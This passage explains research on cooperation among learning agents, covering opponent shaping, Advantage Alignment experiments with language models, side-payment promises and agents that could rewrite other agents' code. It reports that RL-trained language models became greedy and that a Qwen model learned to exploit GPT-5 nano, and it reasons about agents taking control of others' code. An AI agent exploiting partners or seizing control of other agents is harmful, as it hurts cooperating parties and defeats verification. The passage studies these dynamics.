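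An enforcer still depends on its partner's response. Enforcing equal payoffs does not rule out mutual defection, because two players who always defect also have equal payoffs. When McAvoy and colleagues paired the enforcer with a self-interested learner in a game with infrequent rewards, payoffs rose on average, but the learner did not always find the cooperative behaviour that would have benefited it.

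### Shaping how a partner learns

In opponent shaping, an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more while considering how its actions will affect what its partner learns next. An ordinary learning agent also adjusts its behaviour to earn more, but treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the first opponent-shaping algorithm, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which learned tit for tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

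LOLA needs too much computation for large language models, because the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, therefore used a simpler method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

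own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × sum of own past advantages,

where β sets how much the second term matters, and the full formula gives less weight to advantages further in the past.

Suppose β is 1 and helping has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent's past advantages add up to 0.5, the total is −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If they add up to −0.5, the total is −2.5 and it becomes less likely to help. The agent thus learns to help a partner when their interaction has gone well and to withhold help when it hasn't.

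Piche and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open language models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its name and action labels disguised, and two games about dividing items that players valued differently. The models became greedy in all three games, even models that had started out fairly cooperative. Rewarding each agent for the players' combined payoff produced cooperators, but greedy agents easily exploited them.

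Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with cooperators and with copies of themselves, and lost little to defectors. They learned tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In a dividing game without messages, they learned a strategy closer to grim trigger and achieved about 86 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation.

Piche and colleagues also tested whether a new agent could learn to exploit a fixed opponent. In a dividing game with messages, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps, though they ran this test only once. When the opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, new learners ended up cooperating. But they used only the six of eight trained agents that had learned to maximise the players' combined payoff, so the test shows what successful training can achieve without measuring how reliably training succeeds.

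### Why this influence fades when partners change

Players in Piche and colleagues' experiments stayed together for ten rounds, and McAvoy and colleagues' matches averaged 100 rounds. An agent that meets a new partner every round has much less influence.

Tit for tat shows why. In a donation game, the two players' payoffs in a round differ by b + c if only one of them cooperates, and are equal otherwise. Tit for tat copies its partner's previous move, so these differences cancel over a match, except for the effects of its own first move and its partner's last. With b = 3 and c = 1, the total difference cannot exceed 4 points, which is at most 0.04 per round over 100 rounds, but up to 4 in a one-round match.

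The enforcer learned its strategy from 100 different opponents, so changing partners between matches did not prevent it from learning. It still needs a second round with the same partner to use what it has learned.

An agent could teach each stranger to cooperate in future encounters, but other agents would get most of the benefit. Suppose teaching turns a defector into a permanent cooperator. In a population of 1,000, the teacher meets its former pupil about once every 999 rounds. With b = 3, it gains about 0.003 per round, and so does every other agent that might meet the pupil. If teaching lowers the teacher's payoff at all, selection favours agents that leave the teaching to others. Teaching strangers is therefore much like cooperating in a donation game with the whole population.

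A public record can restore some of this influence, because later partners can respond to how an agent treated earlier ones. But that requires many agents to respond in similar ways, whereas a single agent can use a zero-determinant strategy on its own.

### Paying a partner to cooperate

A binding promise of payment can change a stranger's behaviour in a single encounter. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose agent A promises to pay B 1.1 if B cooperates. Cooperating then earns B 0.1 more than defecting, whatever A does. Cooperation is B's dominant choice whenever the promised payment exceeds c.

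If only A makes a promise, A still prefers to defect. A receives 3 from B and pays 1.1, which leaves A with 1.9 and B with 0.1. Both do better than under mutual defection, though B only slightly. If both promise 1.1, both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each earns 2.

Promises like these could spread even if they started out rare. Suppose a few agents make them and accept other agents' promises, but otherwise defect. They earn 2 from each other and lose nothing against agents that ignore promises. Once these agents are common, a defector gets no help from them unless it makes a promise, and then it has to pay what it promised and earns only 1.9. If each promise also had a fee of 0.1, promise-makers could spread only if they made up more than 5 per cent of a population that otherwise ignored promises.

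Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005) showed that freely chosen side payments can fail to produce an efficient outcome, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts are free and binding. This happens because players can use promises to gain an advantage over each other. A player can promise payments that depend on its own action, which changes its own incentives and can cancel the effect of its partner's promise.

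This can happen in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If each player promises 2.1 for the other's cooperation, both cooperate and earn 3. But player A can do better by making two different promises:

- A will pay B 3 if A itself cooperates. This more than cancels the 2.1 that B has promised for A's cooperation, so A now prefers to defect whatever B does.
- A will pay B 1.1 if A defects and B cooperates. B then earns 1.1 by cooperating with a defector, compared with 1 by defecting.

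A now defects and B cooperates. A earns 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 instead of 3, and B earns only 1.1. The original pair of promises is not an equilibrium because A gains by deviating, and B could try the same thing.

In a donation game, a player who defects while paying its partner to cooperate earns slightly less than the b − c it would get from mutual cooperation. This trick is profitable only in offensive games, where defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector.

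In *CoopEval*, language models earned more with contracts than with any other mechanism before selection, but someone had to enforce the contracts. Hadfield and Koh note that real contracts rarely cover every possibility and are sometimes impossible to enforce. People often fill the gaps with informal agreements, which they honour because they value the continuing relationship, but strangers who will never meet again don't have that reason to honour them.

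Payment also has to matter to the agent that receives it. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers usually train AI agents for narrow goals, such as serving as many customers as possible, so receiving money may not affect an agent's choices. Someone must also be answerable when an agent fails to pay. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering every agent to a legally accountable person or company, or giving agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize.

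### When one agent can alter another's code

None of the evolutionary models described so far lets one agent rewrite another's code, though such a model may exist. The closest is a second interpretation of Heller and Mohlin's deception model, in which an agent's level stands for social status. When two agents meet, the one with higher status sometimes gains control of the other's actions. Cooperation then survives only if gaining control requires a large enough reduction in payoff. In a donation game with c = 1, this reduction divided by the probability of gaining control must be at least 1.

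Control in that model has the same limit as deception. The dominant agent can only dictate actions that the other agent's goals could sometimes favour, so it cannot make a selfish agent cooperate. An agent that could rewrite another agent's code would have no such limit. It would gain b by controlling a defector, but only c by controlling a cooperator, which would have helped anyway. With b = 3 and c = 1, control would be worth up to three times as much among defectors as among cooperators. Selection for the ability to control others might therefore be strongest where cooperation has already failed.

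This calculation assumes that few agents can rewrite others and that each change lasts for one encounter. It does not show what would happen if most agents could do this, or how much they would spend on protecting themselves. If the changes were permanent, turning a defector into a cooperator would mostly benefit that agent's later partners, as teaching does. It could also create unconditional cooperators for other agents to exploit.

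Rewriting would also make program equilibrium harder to sustain. If a third agent can change a program after FairBot has read it, FairBot's proof may not hold for the program that runs.
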